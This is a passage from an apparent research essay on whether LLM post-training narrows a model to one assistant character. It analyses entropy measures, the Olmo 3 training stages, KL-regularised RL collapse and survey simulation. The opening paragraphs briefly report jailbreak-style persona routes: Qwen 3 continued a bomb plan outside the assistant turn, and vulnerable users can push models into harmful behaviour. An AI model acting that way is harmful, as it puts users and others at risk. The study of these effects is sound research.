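Developers mostly test the assistant. If the assistant has become the whole network, the good behaviour they see in tests is the network's own, and any other character a user coaxes out will have the same values. *On the functional self of LLMs* says that full internalisation of the assistant "would be great news" for this reason. If there are only personas, by contrast, its author expects methods such as RLHF to have shallow effects and jailbreaks to be hard to prevent.

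The weak form is much less reassuring. A split of 54 to 46 is a very slight preference for harmlessness. In the informal test of Qwen 3, the model continued a user's plan to build a bomb much more readily than it would have in the assistant's turn, though it sometimes recast the plan as curiosity. Lu and colleagues also find that emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own workings can move a model from its usual persona into harmful or bizarre behaviour. The same mechanism that spreads the assistant's good preferences to other speakers will also spread its bad ones, as it did in the Llama model whose assistant had learned to give reckless financial advice.

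## Why low variety in a model's output does not show a single character

The suppression and replacement views try to explain what happened to a model's other characters. On the variety view, the usual measurements don't yet show that anything happened to them. A score for how much repeated answers differ doesn't measure the number of speakers, because one speaker can give very different answers on different days and several speakers can give nearly the same answer.

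Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own work. They measure distributional diversity, the statistical spread of the answers, but not representational diversity, the presence of answers that reflect different perspectives. They note that a model could keep a wide spread while losing viewpoints, or show little spread while keeping the viewpoints that matter most. A supporter of the variety view can therefore accept every figure in their paper without taking a position on how many characters the model has.

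### Splitting entropy by character

Let $Y$ be the answer to a prompt and $C$ the character who gives it. Then

$$H(Y) = I(Y;C) + H(Y \mid C).$$

$H(Y)$ is the total entropy of the answer. The mutual information, $I(Y;C)$, is the number of bits by which knowing the character reduces uncertainty about the answer. The answer gives the same number of bits about the character, so $I(Y;C)$ cannot exceed $H(C)$, the entropy of the character. $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the character is known, or how unpredictable a single character is on average. An experiment that doesn't record which character is speaking can estimate only $H(Y)$.

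Suppose a model has four equally likely characters, and each always answers with a different fixed line. The entropy of the answer is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, all of which come from character, because the character determines the line. Now suppose another model has only one character, who chooses among 16 lines with equal probability. Its total entropy is 4 bits, twice that of the first model, but none of it comes from character.

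A fall in entropy is just as ambiguous. A base model might have four equally likely characters, each choosing evenly among four lines of its own. Its answers then have 4 bits of entropy, 2 from the character and 2 from the choice of line. If post-training leaves every character with a single line, the entropy falls to 2 bits though all four characters remain. It also falls to 2 bits if post-training removes three of the characters and leaves the fourth with all four lines.

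Now suppose that the four characters have one line each but turn up 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent of the time. The entropy of the character is

$$-0.97\log_2 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.24 \text{ bits}.$$

A researcher who drew sixteen answers would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing only the common character, and would need about 300 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a given rare one. The model may still be able to produce all four when asked. If the researcher asks for each character equally often and the model complies, the answers carry 2 bits of information about character, although nothing in the network has changed. Mutual information therefore has one value for default behaviour, where the prompt leaves the character open, and another for steerability, where the prompt specifies it.

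The prompt can also reduce variety. The retired teacher, the councillor and the teenager would all say Paris if asked for the capital of France, so the entropy would be zero however many of them the model could voice. The equation also holds if $C$ stands for topic or mood. Researchers have to decide what counts as a character before they measure, because any group of similar answers can look like a speaker afterwards.

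### What the common measures capture

Next-word entropy is the easiest measure to compute, because the network supplies the probabilities directly. Summing it along a whole answer and averaging over the possible texts gives $H(Y)$. However, researchers often report it at a single position, where it can be low with several characters or high with only one. The teacher and the councillor might both begin a piece about the library with "I", which would make the entropy at the first word low. The assistant alone might choose between "sad", "sorry" and "disappointed", which would make the entropy at that word high.

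Distinct n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of $n$ words, measure wording. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) defines the score as the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. The phrases "the library closed" and "the library reopened" contain four two-word runs, three of them different, so they score 0.75. Long answers tend to repeat common runs, so an adjusted version divides instead by the number of different n-grams that random draws would produce at that length.

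A single articulate character can score well on variety of wording by rephrasing one opinion many times. Karouzos and colleagues found that during the post-training of Olmo 3, wording often became more varied while meaning became less varied. A teenage character who relies on the same few slang words would lower the score, even though nobody would mistake the teenager's posts for the assistant's.

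Embedding distance comes closer to what the answers mean. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the usual score is

$$1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),$$

which is 0 when all the answers have the same embedding and near 1 when they are unrelated. But an embedding mixes topic, opinion and tone. The teacher and the councillor disagree about the library, yet their letters may lie close together because both are about a library closure. Two answers from the assistant, one about council budgets and one about children's books, may lie further apart.

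The number of effective modes, or Vendi score, is meant to count the kinds of answer in a sample. To compute it, one takes a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers, divides it by the number of answers $K$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result and calculates $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i)$. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. If the sixteen fall into four unrelated groups of four identical answers, the score is 4. Those groups could be four plots from the same narrator, so a score of 4 does not show that there are four characters. Karouzos and colleagues compute this score from the same embeddings as their distance measure, so they warn that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

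Karouzos and colleagues also use a classifier that judges whether pairs of answers support or contradict each other, which comes closer to measuring viewpoint than the other measures do. On one set of contested questions, a post-trained model's answers contradicted one another on balance. They could not tell whether the model was sampling different stances or was incoherent.

### Why a higher temperature need not add speakers

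Even if other characters are unlikely rather than absent, raising the temperature may not reveal them, because temperature acts on each token separately and a character is a pattern that runs through many tokens.

Suppose the model's first word settles which of the four characters will speak, with probabilities of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent. A temperature of 2 changes these to about 77 per cent for the common character and just under 8 per cent for each of the others. But it also flattens the probabilities for every later word. If this raises the chance of an out-of-place word from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the share of 100-word letters without any such word falls from 90 to 13 per cent. The teenager therefore appears more often, but most of the teenager's letters contain at least one out-of-place word.

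In the equation, a higher temperature usually increases $H(Y \mid C)$, while $I(Y;C)$ may go up or down. As the temperature approaches infinity, every token becomes equally likely whatever the prompt. Entropy is then at its maximum, and the answer carries no information about the character.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to produce varied populations of simulated people from 7-billion-parameter chat models, either by raising the temperature, up to 2.0, or by putting a different text before each question. In one task, the models were asked which colour they associated with each of 199 words. In a regression on how much the simulated people differed, the coefficient was 0.294 for changing the prompt and 0.093 for raising the temperature. But unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, and scrambled versions of them, added more diversity than a stated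 age, home town and occupation did, so even differences between simulated people can be noise.

Another of their tasks shows the difference between noise and structure more clearly. One question was whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Earlier research had found that two people picked at random agree about half the time, and that their disagreements are structured. For the names of American politicians, a clustering method gave a 69 per cent probability that people held more than one underlying concept. The simulated people agreed with one another no more than real people do, but the same method usually found little sign that their different answers came from consistently different concepts.

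### The 2023 dispute about RLHF and entropy

The choice of measure was already at issue in the first argument over whether RLHF causes mode collapse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared three OpenAI models: the base model code-davinci-002, the fine-tuned text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The post first used davinci as the base model, as janus had, but switched after commenters pointed out that the other two models came from code-davinci-002.

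The post measured next-token entropy on four prompts that called for a random number up to 100. Two came from janus's essay, and two new ones imitated a Python session and a command line. Text-davinci-003 did not concentrate its probability on 97 as text-davinci-002 had, and in some cases the RLHF model had higher entropy than the base model.

The cases of higher entropy are weaker evidence than they first appear. According to the post, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three on a further prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", but text-davinci-002 did not seem to be answering with a number in the range. In the comments, the author concedes that switching the base model from davinci to code-davinci-002 removed every case in which its entropy was starkly the lowest. OpenAI's interface also returned only some of the token probabilities, so the exact entropies are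 uncertain.

The post also revisits the 4chan story, in which janus's narrator kept walking out. With davinci at a temperature of 0.3, someone left in six of the first ten continuations, and three became repetitive. This suggests that fine-tuning may not have caused the walkouts. But davinci was not the right base model, and the low temperature would also have reduced variety.

The post attributes its results to the KL penalty, which also limits how far an RLHF model's entropy can fall. Ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks this penalty. An addendum notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after the post was written, gives an example of RLHF lowering entropy. The post still claims that there is no strong argument for expecting RLHF to cause more collapse than fine-tuning does.

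One commenter suspected that the post was measuring the wrong thing. A model could have many choices for the next word and still end every story at a wedding party, just as a chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many good moves at every turn that all lead to the same win. The commenter reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 kept writing rhyming verse against explicit instructions, and that a few hours of trying to get Japanese waka from text-davinci-003 had not produced a usable poem. Text-davinci-002, by contrast, changed topics and forms easily.

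The commenter proposed measuring entropy over longer passages or comparing embeddings. The author had already tried OpenAI's embeddings but gave up because they placed similar completions far apart, and said the post was not meant to dispute the earlier results. Both sides may well be right, since a model can spread its random numbers more evenly than another and still write a narrower range of poems. Neither observation shows how many characters the model has, though the rhymes that persisted despite instructions are relevant to steerability.

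In April 2026, nostalgebraist observed that recent assistants seemed more varied in style yet less coherent as characters. This is a subjective impression, and no measurements support it. If it is correct, a rising variety score could mean that the assistant has become less consistent, without any other character having returned.

### Whether a large loss of variety is still evidence

One objection is that a large loss of variety must still be some evidence that a model has lost its range of characters. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) treats the two losses as closely connected. It says post-training causes mode collapse towards a generic, educated, accommodating assistant, and that the resulting model "struggles to be anything else", whether a six-year-old child or a struggling student.

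The reply is sound for default behaviour. Mutual information cannot exceed total entropy, so if answers to a prompt have only 0.5 bits of entropy, differences between characters account for at most 0.5 bits. Two equally likely characters who never gave the same answer would produce at least 1 bit. Low enough entropy on a question where characters would disagree therefore shows that one character dominates by default, but not whether the others would appear on request, as the 97 per cent example illustrates.

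A fall in variety is weak evidence that a model has lost characters if a model that kept them all would probably show it too. Suppose a large fall would occur 95 per cent of the time in a model that had lost its characters and 80 per cent of the time in one that had kept them. Seeing the fall would then raise the probability that the characters were lost from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent. The 80 per cent is invented, but a high figure seems reasonable because post-training reduces variety for reasons unrelated to who is speaking. Developers train on answers from a few sources and reward correct solutions. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on some coding problems, most of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers.

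A drop in variety would be stronger evidence of a single character if it were largest on questions that the base model's characters answer differently. Failure to voice a character the model had been asked for would be stronger evidence still. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* describes this kind of failure in its six-year-old example, but a variety score on an ordinary prompt does not test for it.

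### Measuring variation between characters and within one

A better experiment would be to request each character by name or description, sample many answers from each, and compare how much answers differ between characters with how much they differ within one character. This estimates $I(Y;C)$ with the researcher choosing $C$. For two equally likely characters, the value ranges from 0 bits if their answers have the same distribution to 1 bit if their answers never overlap.

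*ReSteer* (2026) applies this idea to robots, using the mutual information between instruction and action in a given situation. If a robot's actions barely depend on the instruction, no instruction can reliably steer it. High mutual information is necessary for steering but not enough, since a robot could respond to each instruction with a different wrong action.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for long texts, so it is simpler to score some feature of the answers and split its variance in the same way. Suppose readers rate letters about the library for harshness from 0 to 10. In the base model, the teacher's letters average 2, the councillor's 5 and the teenager's 8, and each character's letters have a variance of 4. The variance between the three averages is 6, so character accounts for 60 per cent of the total variance of 10.

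After post-training the total falls to 7, and two different changes could produce that figure. The averages might stay the same while each character becomes more consistent, with a variance of 1. Character then accounts for 86 per cent of the total, and the voices are easier to tell apart than before. Alternatively, the averages might converge on 4.5, 5 and 5.5 while each character's variance rises to about 6.8. Character then accounts for only 2 per cent of the total.

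In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight chat models 1,144 personas, each defined by 26 attributes such as age, country and hobbies, and collected three self-introductions from every persona. They estimated the number of dimensions along which the introductions varied, and the share of variation in seven linguistic features that came from differences between personas. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, had the highest number of dimensions, at 26.5, but the lowest share due to persona, at 0.17. Most of the variation in those features was therefore between repeated attempts at the same persona. Qwen3-4B had one of the lowest numbers of dimensions, 17.5, but the highest share due to persona, 0.51. The two measures therefore rank these models in opposite order.

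Persona can also account for too much of the variance in a model's answers. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Among the real participants, those attributes explained 19 per cent of the variance in answers. In the simulated answers, the variance due to persona equalled 62 per cent of the total human variance for Gemini and 47 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Variation between repeated runs of the same persona was only 12 per cent of the variation that the attributes left unexplained among real people.

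These characters differ too much from one another, and each one is too consistent. A set of caricatures would score close to 100 per cent, so it is more useful to compare a model's score with the human share. The differences between characters should also match those between the people they represent. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that differences between a model's personas were only weakly related to disagreement between the corresponding human groups, and sometimes ran in the opposite direction.

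None of these results shows what post-training changed, because none compares a chat model with its base. Murthy and colleagues come closer to that comparison. Their colour task compares two choices by the same simulated person with the choices of different people. Preference training lowered the resulting score by about 0.5, while humans score 15.8 on the same measure. But most of their comparisons were with models that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and they left out the only base model, Llama 2, because it gave too many invalid answers.

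Researchers comparing the model with a base model would also need more than the share of variance. If post-training lowered the average harshness of the teacher, the councillor and the teenager by one point each and left each character's variance at 4, the differences between the averages would not change, so the share would stay at 60 per cent. To detect this shift, which would count against the suppression view, researchers would have to compare each character's average with the base model's average for that character and with letters by real people.

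## Which stage of training narrows the output

Variety scores can show when in training the output becomes less varied, although they don't count the characters a model can play. The loss has three main explanations. Training on assistant answers may teach the model to be one character. Optimising any reward may concentrate probability on the highest-scoring outputs, whichever character is speaking. Or the training answers may be too alike, so a model that imitates them becomes uniform too.

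If reward optimisation causes the loss of character range, the loss should appear during preference training or reinforcement learning. If uniform data cause it, it should appear during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and broader data should reduce it. If learning the assistant character causes it, it could appear at any stage that uses assistant answers, so this explanation is the hardest to test.

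### Earlier attempts to blame one stage

Other researchers continued to link RLHF to collapse after janus withdrew the claim that it had caused the collapse of text-davinci-002. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models. *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) found, according to Karouzos and colleagues, that RLHF makes answers more alike, both for the same input and across different inputs.

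O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured each step of a controlled pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next tokens and the variety of whole outputs differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite this work as attributing the loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward step. They also cite Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), who found the steepest drop in storytelling variety at DPO, and Dang and colleagues (2025), who attributed the drop in variety on reasoning tasks to SFT. All of these findings could be correct for the models studied, but a change of training method usually brings a change of training data, and earlier work had not separated the two.

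### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate them with 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Besides the base model, these come from three lines of training:

- *Think* (three checkpoints) learns from reasoning traces by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then goes through DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
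- *Instruct* (three checkpoints) goes through the same stages with different data. Its 2.2 million SFT examples come from more sources, including three OpenAI models, and omit the reasoning traces.
- *RL-Zero* (six checkpoints) skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general set of tasks.

The 15 tasks cover summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and contested topics. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and discarded any reasoning before the final answer. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score. Because of rounding, the rows do not always add up exactly.

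| Line and task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Think, contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 |
| Instruct, contested topics (PRISM) | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | none | none | −7 | 93 |

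The average number of effective modes fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Think's sixteen answers amounted to only 1.3 modes. Sampling settings don't explain the fall, because the base model's semantic diversity would have been somewhat higher at its own recommended settings.

The Instruct figure for SFT is easy to misread because Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62 per cent of the variety, and Instruct's own SFT reduced the loss to 38 per cent. On the median task, this second round of SFT restored 40 per cent of the lost variety.

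This recovery is the study's best evidence that uniform data cause narrowing, though the second round changed more than the number of sources. Judging by the published scores, the recovery was also very uneven, restoring about 85 per cent of the lost variety on algebra problems but only 13 per cent on PRISM and 12 per cent on stories. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, variety fell further. This may be because the additional teachers solve equations in different ways but all answer contested questions as an assistant would. If so, adding more teachers of the same kind will do little for character range.

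DPO removed far more variety from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think having less variety left to remove. When a model's answers are already nearly alike, the chosen and rejected answers are close together and DPO has little to push apart. But DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining variety from Instruct, about 37 per cent compared with 11 per cent from Think. The preference data differed as well, and Nguyen's coin-flip tilt likewise appeared at DPO in an Instruct model and never in a Think model. DPO on chat answers may therefore have effects that DPO on reasoning does not.

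### More words, fewer meanings

On the story task, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model's stories therefore used more varied words but had more similar content. Part of the rise in wording variety may only reflect the base model repeating itself at low temperature, since it scored 0.36 at the recommended settings. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the stories of both final models to the base model's 97 per cent of the time.

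Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, to test whether the reasoning had narrowed the answers. They report that no variety returned, but in their own scores the semantic diversity of Reddit post summaries rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. However, the share of summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38 to 13 per cent, so much of the added variety may have come from bad summaries. On PRISM the diversity score barely moved, from 0.09 to 0.10, so the narrowing on that dataset is in the weights and does not depend on the reasoning format.

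### Wrong answers and narrowing among right ones

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, and that loss of variety is desirable. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* describes the distribution that training would produce if it only removed incorrect answers and left the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. Suppose a base model gives one correct solution 30 per cent of the time, another 10 per cent, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Removing only the wrong answers would raise the two correct solutions to 75 and 25 per cent. If training instead produced 99 and 1 per cent, it would also have narrowed the range of correct answers.

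Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring semantic diversity both across all sixteen answers and across only the correct ones. For the final Think model on GSM8K, diversity fell by 0.121 across all answers (from 0.172 to 0.051) and by 0.085 across correct answers (from 0.135 to 0.050). Most of the loss therefore remained when they excluded wrong answers.

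On IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, they attribute 83 per cent of the loss to real narrowing. The share is 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, 38 per cent on the programming test MBPP and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, another programming test. Shares calculated from their published averages are higher for several tasks, including about 65 per cent for Think on MBPP. The averages among correct answers include only prompts that a model solved at least twice, so they cover different problems for each model. The order of the tasks is more reliable than the exact shares.

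This method doesn't work for the tasks where character matters most, such as writing a letter to the editor, because they have no correct answer. An ill-informed rant might be a good portrayal of the teenager even if it is an error by an assistant's standards. If trainers treat it as an error, their quality control removes the character.

### What the training objective favours

Part of the narrowing may follow from the objective itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the best possible policy is itself concentrated on one kind of answer, so better optimisation can't help. Their argument uses the KL-penalty optimum described earlier. For two answers to the same prompt, it gives

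$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

One way output can collapse is through unequal rewards combined with a weak penalty. Suppose two newsletters are equally likely before training and receive rewards of 0.81 and 0.80. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.1, the higher-scoring one ends up only 1.1 times as likely as the other. With $\beta$ at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example of a weak penalty, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely.

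The other route combines equal rewards with a reference model that already strongly favors some answers. Equal rewards leave relative odds unchanged, so two correct answers that start at 99 to 1 stay at 99 to 1, however small $\beta$ is. The final model therefore keeps any such imbalance left by SFT.

The result depends on these conditions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward for which the same objective has an optimum with two peaks. This reward has to be higher for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely, and ordinary reward models are not designed to make that adjustment. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because every answer keeps a non-zero probability. The two papers mean different things by collapse. An answer with odds of 1 to 22,000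 has a non-zero probability, but hardly any user will see it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes the loss of variety. The usual penalty, reverse KL, is high when the model produces text that the reference model rarely would. Forward KL is high when the model stops producing text that the reference model often produces. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reverse form and predicts that the forward form would help, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues find that switching between them does not reliably preserve variety. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first paper proposes minimising forward KL to an ideal distribution of valid answers, while GX-Chen and colleagues analyse forward KL as a penalty added to a reward. In a small controlled test, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization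 for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its own method with several standard penalties, including both forms of KL. The standard penalties either reduced correctness or moved the model further from the reference model's mix of correct answers.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty at all. For that case, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising average reward is enough to cause collapse. In their idealised model, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes changes at the rate

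$$p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60 per cent of the time, another 30 per cent, and a wrong answer 10 per cent, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the wrong one. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1. The more common one still gains on the other, at a rate of 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, only because it was already more common.

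Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. But in this example, both advantages shrink towards zero as the wrong answer disappears, so the gap widens more and more slowly. A training run may end long before the less common answer disappears.

None of these arguments explains the largest drop in the Olmo 3 study, which came during SFT. SFT has no reward to maximise, and ideally the model learns to reproduce the training answers with the same variety. A large loss at that stage is a reason to examine those answers.

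### What happens without supervised fine-tuning

RL-Zero's 93 per cent is limited evidence that reward optimisation alone does little damage, because most of the RL-Zero models learned little, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. These models solved 50 to 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. The judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

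Some losses were also much larger than the average. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the judge preferred RL-Zero-General's answers to the base model's 77 per cent of the time, but the model had lost about half its semantic diversity. It kept 91 per cent of that diversity on PRISM and 97 per cent on stories. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning nearly halved the semantic diversity of correct GSM8K answers, from 0.137 to 0.074. Accuracy rose by only about three percentage points, far too little for the removal of mistakes to explain the drop in diversity.

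Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found a more general loss. They trained a Qwen base model and a Llama chat model with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics and easier problems, and counted the distinct final answers over the whole run. For comparison, they sampled the same number of answers from the original models. The trained models produced fewer distinct answers than the originals and eventually solved fewer of the training problems.

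Answers also became less varied on problems that a model had not yet solved, for which it had received no reward. Song and colleagues conclude that narrowing learned on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones. If the same happens with characters, training on ordinary questions could reduce the range of voices in stories and letters that the trainers never scored. This is a guess, because the number of distinct answers to a mathematics problem has no obvious connection with which character is speaking.

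### Larger models lose more

All of Karouzos and colleagues' models have 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and there is evidence that the loss grows with size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". Another model labelled the stories by eight attributes, such as location, genre and the main character's name, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels.

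The variety of stories increased with model size for base models but decreased for post-trained models. Zhang and colleagues had first reported this pattern in *NoveltyBench* (2025). It mostly persisted when prompts were designed to encourage variety, except that variety stayed roughly constant across Llama 3 model sizes when the prompt asked for several stories at once.

Large chat models don't write uniform stories for lack of capacity, because base models of the same size write the most varied ones. The comparison includes only base models and finished chat models, so it doesn't identify which stage of training is responsible. The labels also describe the story, not its narrator.

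### How much is due to preference training

In Olmo 3, preference training directly accounts for less than half of the loss. DPO caused 4 of the 62 points that Think lost and 23 of the 66 that Instruct lost, about a third. SFT caused most of the loss on PRISM and stories, where losing viewpoints or voices would matter most. DPO's share there was between 4 and 14 per cent in both lines.

These shares depend on the order of the stages, because a later stage can only remove what earlier ones have left. The study did not include DPO applied directly to the base model, where it might have removed much more. Preference training may also have contributed indirectly. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, and Instruct's SFT data include GPT-4's answers, so SFT may have copied some narrowing that RLHF caused in GPT-4. Something similar may have happened with text-davinci-002.

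The study cannot show whether the loss at SFT comes from learning the assistant character or from imitating uniform answers, because the teachers all write as assistants. An experiment could separate the two by fine-tuning one copy of the base model on answers from a single teenager and another on an equally uniform set of assistant answers. If both copies lost the same amount of variety, the assistant character would not be the cause. A third copy, trained on answers from thousands of different people, would show how much variety SFT can preserve. The researchers would also have to ask each copy to play specific characters, which Karouzos and colleagues did not do.

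RL-Zero fits all three views of what happened to the other characters. On the suppression view, it kept its variety because a correct answer to a mathematics problem is little evidence about the speaker. The answer could have come from a teacher, a student or a textbook, so the mix of speakers should stay about the same. On the replacement view, RL-Zero never trained on millions of assistant answers, so it had no assistant to replace the other characters. The result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning alone turns a network into a single agent, but only slightly, because most of these models changed little.

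On the variety view, RL-Zero's 93 per cent measures distances between embeddings, and RL-Zero may have kept the base model's mistakes and digressions as well as its speakers. A direct test would ask both RL-Zero and Think's SFT checkpoint, which kept only 38 per cent of the base model's variety, to write letters as the teacher, the councillor and the teenager. If readers found the two sets of letters equally convincing, the 55-point gap in variety would have little to do with character range.

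## How well base and chat models simulate public opinion

A variety score measures how much a model's answers differ, but not how much they should. Opinion surveys provide that standard. If 40 per cent of people strongly oppose a policy, a model that simulates the public accurately should express strong opposition in about 40 per cent of its answers. Pollsters also record each respondent's party, income and religion, so researchers can test whether a simulated Republican answers as real Republicans do.

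### Scoring a model against a survey

Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and compare the distribution of its answers with the distribution of real respondents' answers. They can get the model's distribution from the probabilities it gives to the option letters A, B, C and D as the next token. They can also sample a hundred answers and count each as a simulated respondent, or ask the model to state the percentages. The prompt may describe the respondent, for example as a Democrat.

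A common score is the *total variation distance* (TVD). If $H_i$ is the share of people who choose option $i$ and $M_i$ is the model's share, the distance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |H_i - M_i|.$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of simulated respondents who would have to change their answers to match the real ones. Suppose a town asks its residents whether they favour closing the library:

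| | Strongly favour | Favour | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Residents (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Model (%) | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 |

The differences are 10, 10, 50 and 30 percentage points, which add up to 100. The TVD is half of that, or 0.5. A uniform guess of 25 per cent for every option would have a TVD of 0.2 without any knowledge of the town. The model does worse than this guess because it puts most of its answers on one option.

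TVD ignores the order of the options. If every resident strongly opposed closure, a model that always answered "oppose" and a model that always answered "strongly favour" would both score 1. *Wasserstein distance* is the average number of steps the answers have to move along the scale, so these two models would score 1 and 3. In the library example it is 0.6 for the model and 0.5 for the uniform guess. The gap is smaller than on TVD because many of the model's errors are only one step long.

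### The 2023 finding and a challenge to it

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, first reported that models trained on human feedback had moved away from the distributions of human survey answers. They put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option letter. They scored how closely two sets of answers matched with a rescaled Wasserstein distance, on which 1 is a perfect match. Each of the 60 demographic groups they examined was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was.

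OpenAI's RLHF model, text-davinci-003, matched the answers of political moderates less closely than the base model davinci did, scoring 0.705 compared with 0.792. For very conservative respondents, the scores were 0.661 and 0.772. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of the probability on one option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. On contentious topics it gave the most common answer among liberals and moderates, so it also failed to reproduce the disagreement within those groups. Telling models which group to speak for usually improved the match a little, but they still matched some groups better than others.

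Davinci is the wrong base model here, as it was in janus's comparison. Text-davinci-002, which was fine-tuned without RLHF, is a better comparison. It scored 0.763 for moderates, so a smaller drop remains. AI21's tuned model scored almost the same as its untuned one (0.804 against 0.810), which suggests that the size of the loss depends on how a developer trains the model.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) raises a more serious objection. The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, such as the respondent's sex and whether she had given birth in the past year. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different orderings of the options, base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options on every question, including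 those that nearly all Americans answer the same way.

A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will look closest to whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, this explains why base models seemed to represent moderates and people on low incomes, and the apparent shift towards liberal, wealthy and educated groups after RLHF could also be an artefact. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when they reordered the options, but this does not rule out the problem, because an even distribution stays even in any order.

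Later results for small models are consistent with this. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports a Wasserstein distance of 0.173 for Llama 2 7B with its best simple prompt, compared with 0.178 for a uniform guess and 0.031 for a fresh sample of real people. Llama 3 70B did better, at 0.138, and fine-tuning on other surveys reduced the distances much further. A small base model can therefore score better than a chat model just by having no definite opinion, and such a score would not be evidence about the range of its characters.

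### Describing opinions and producing them

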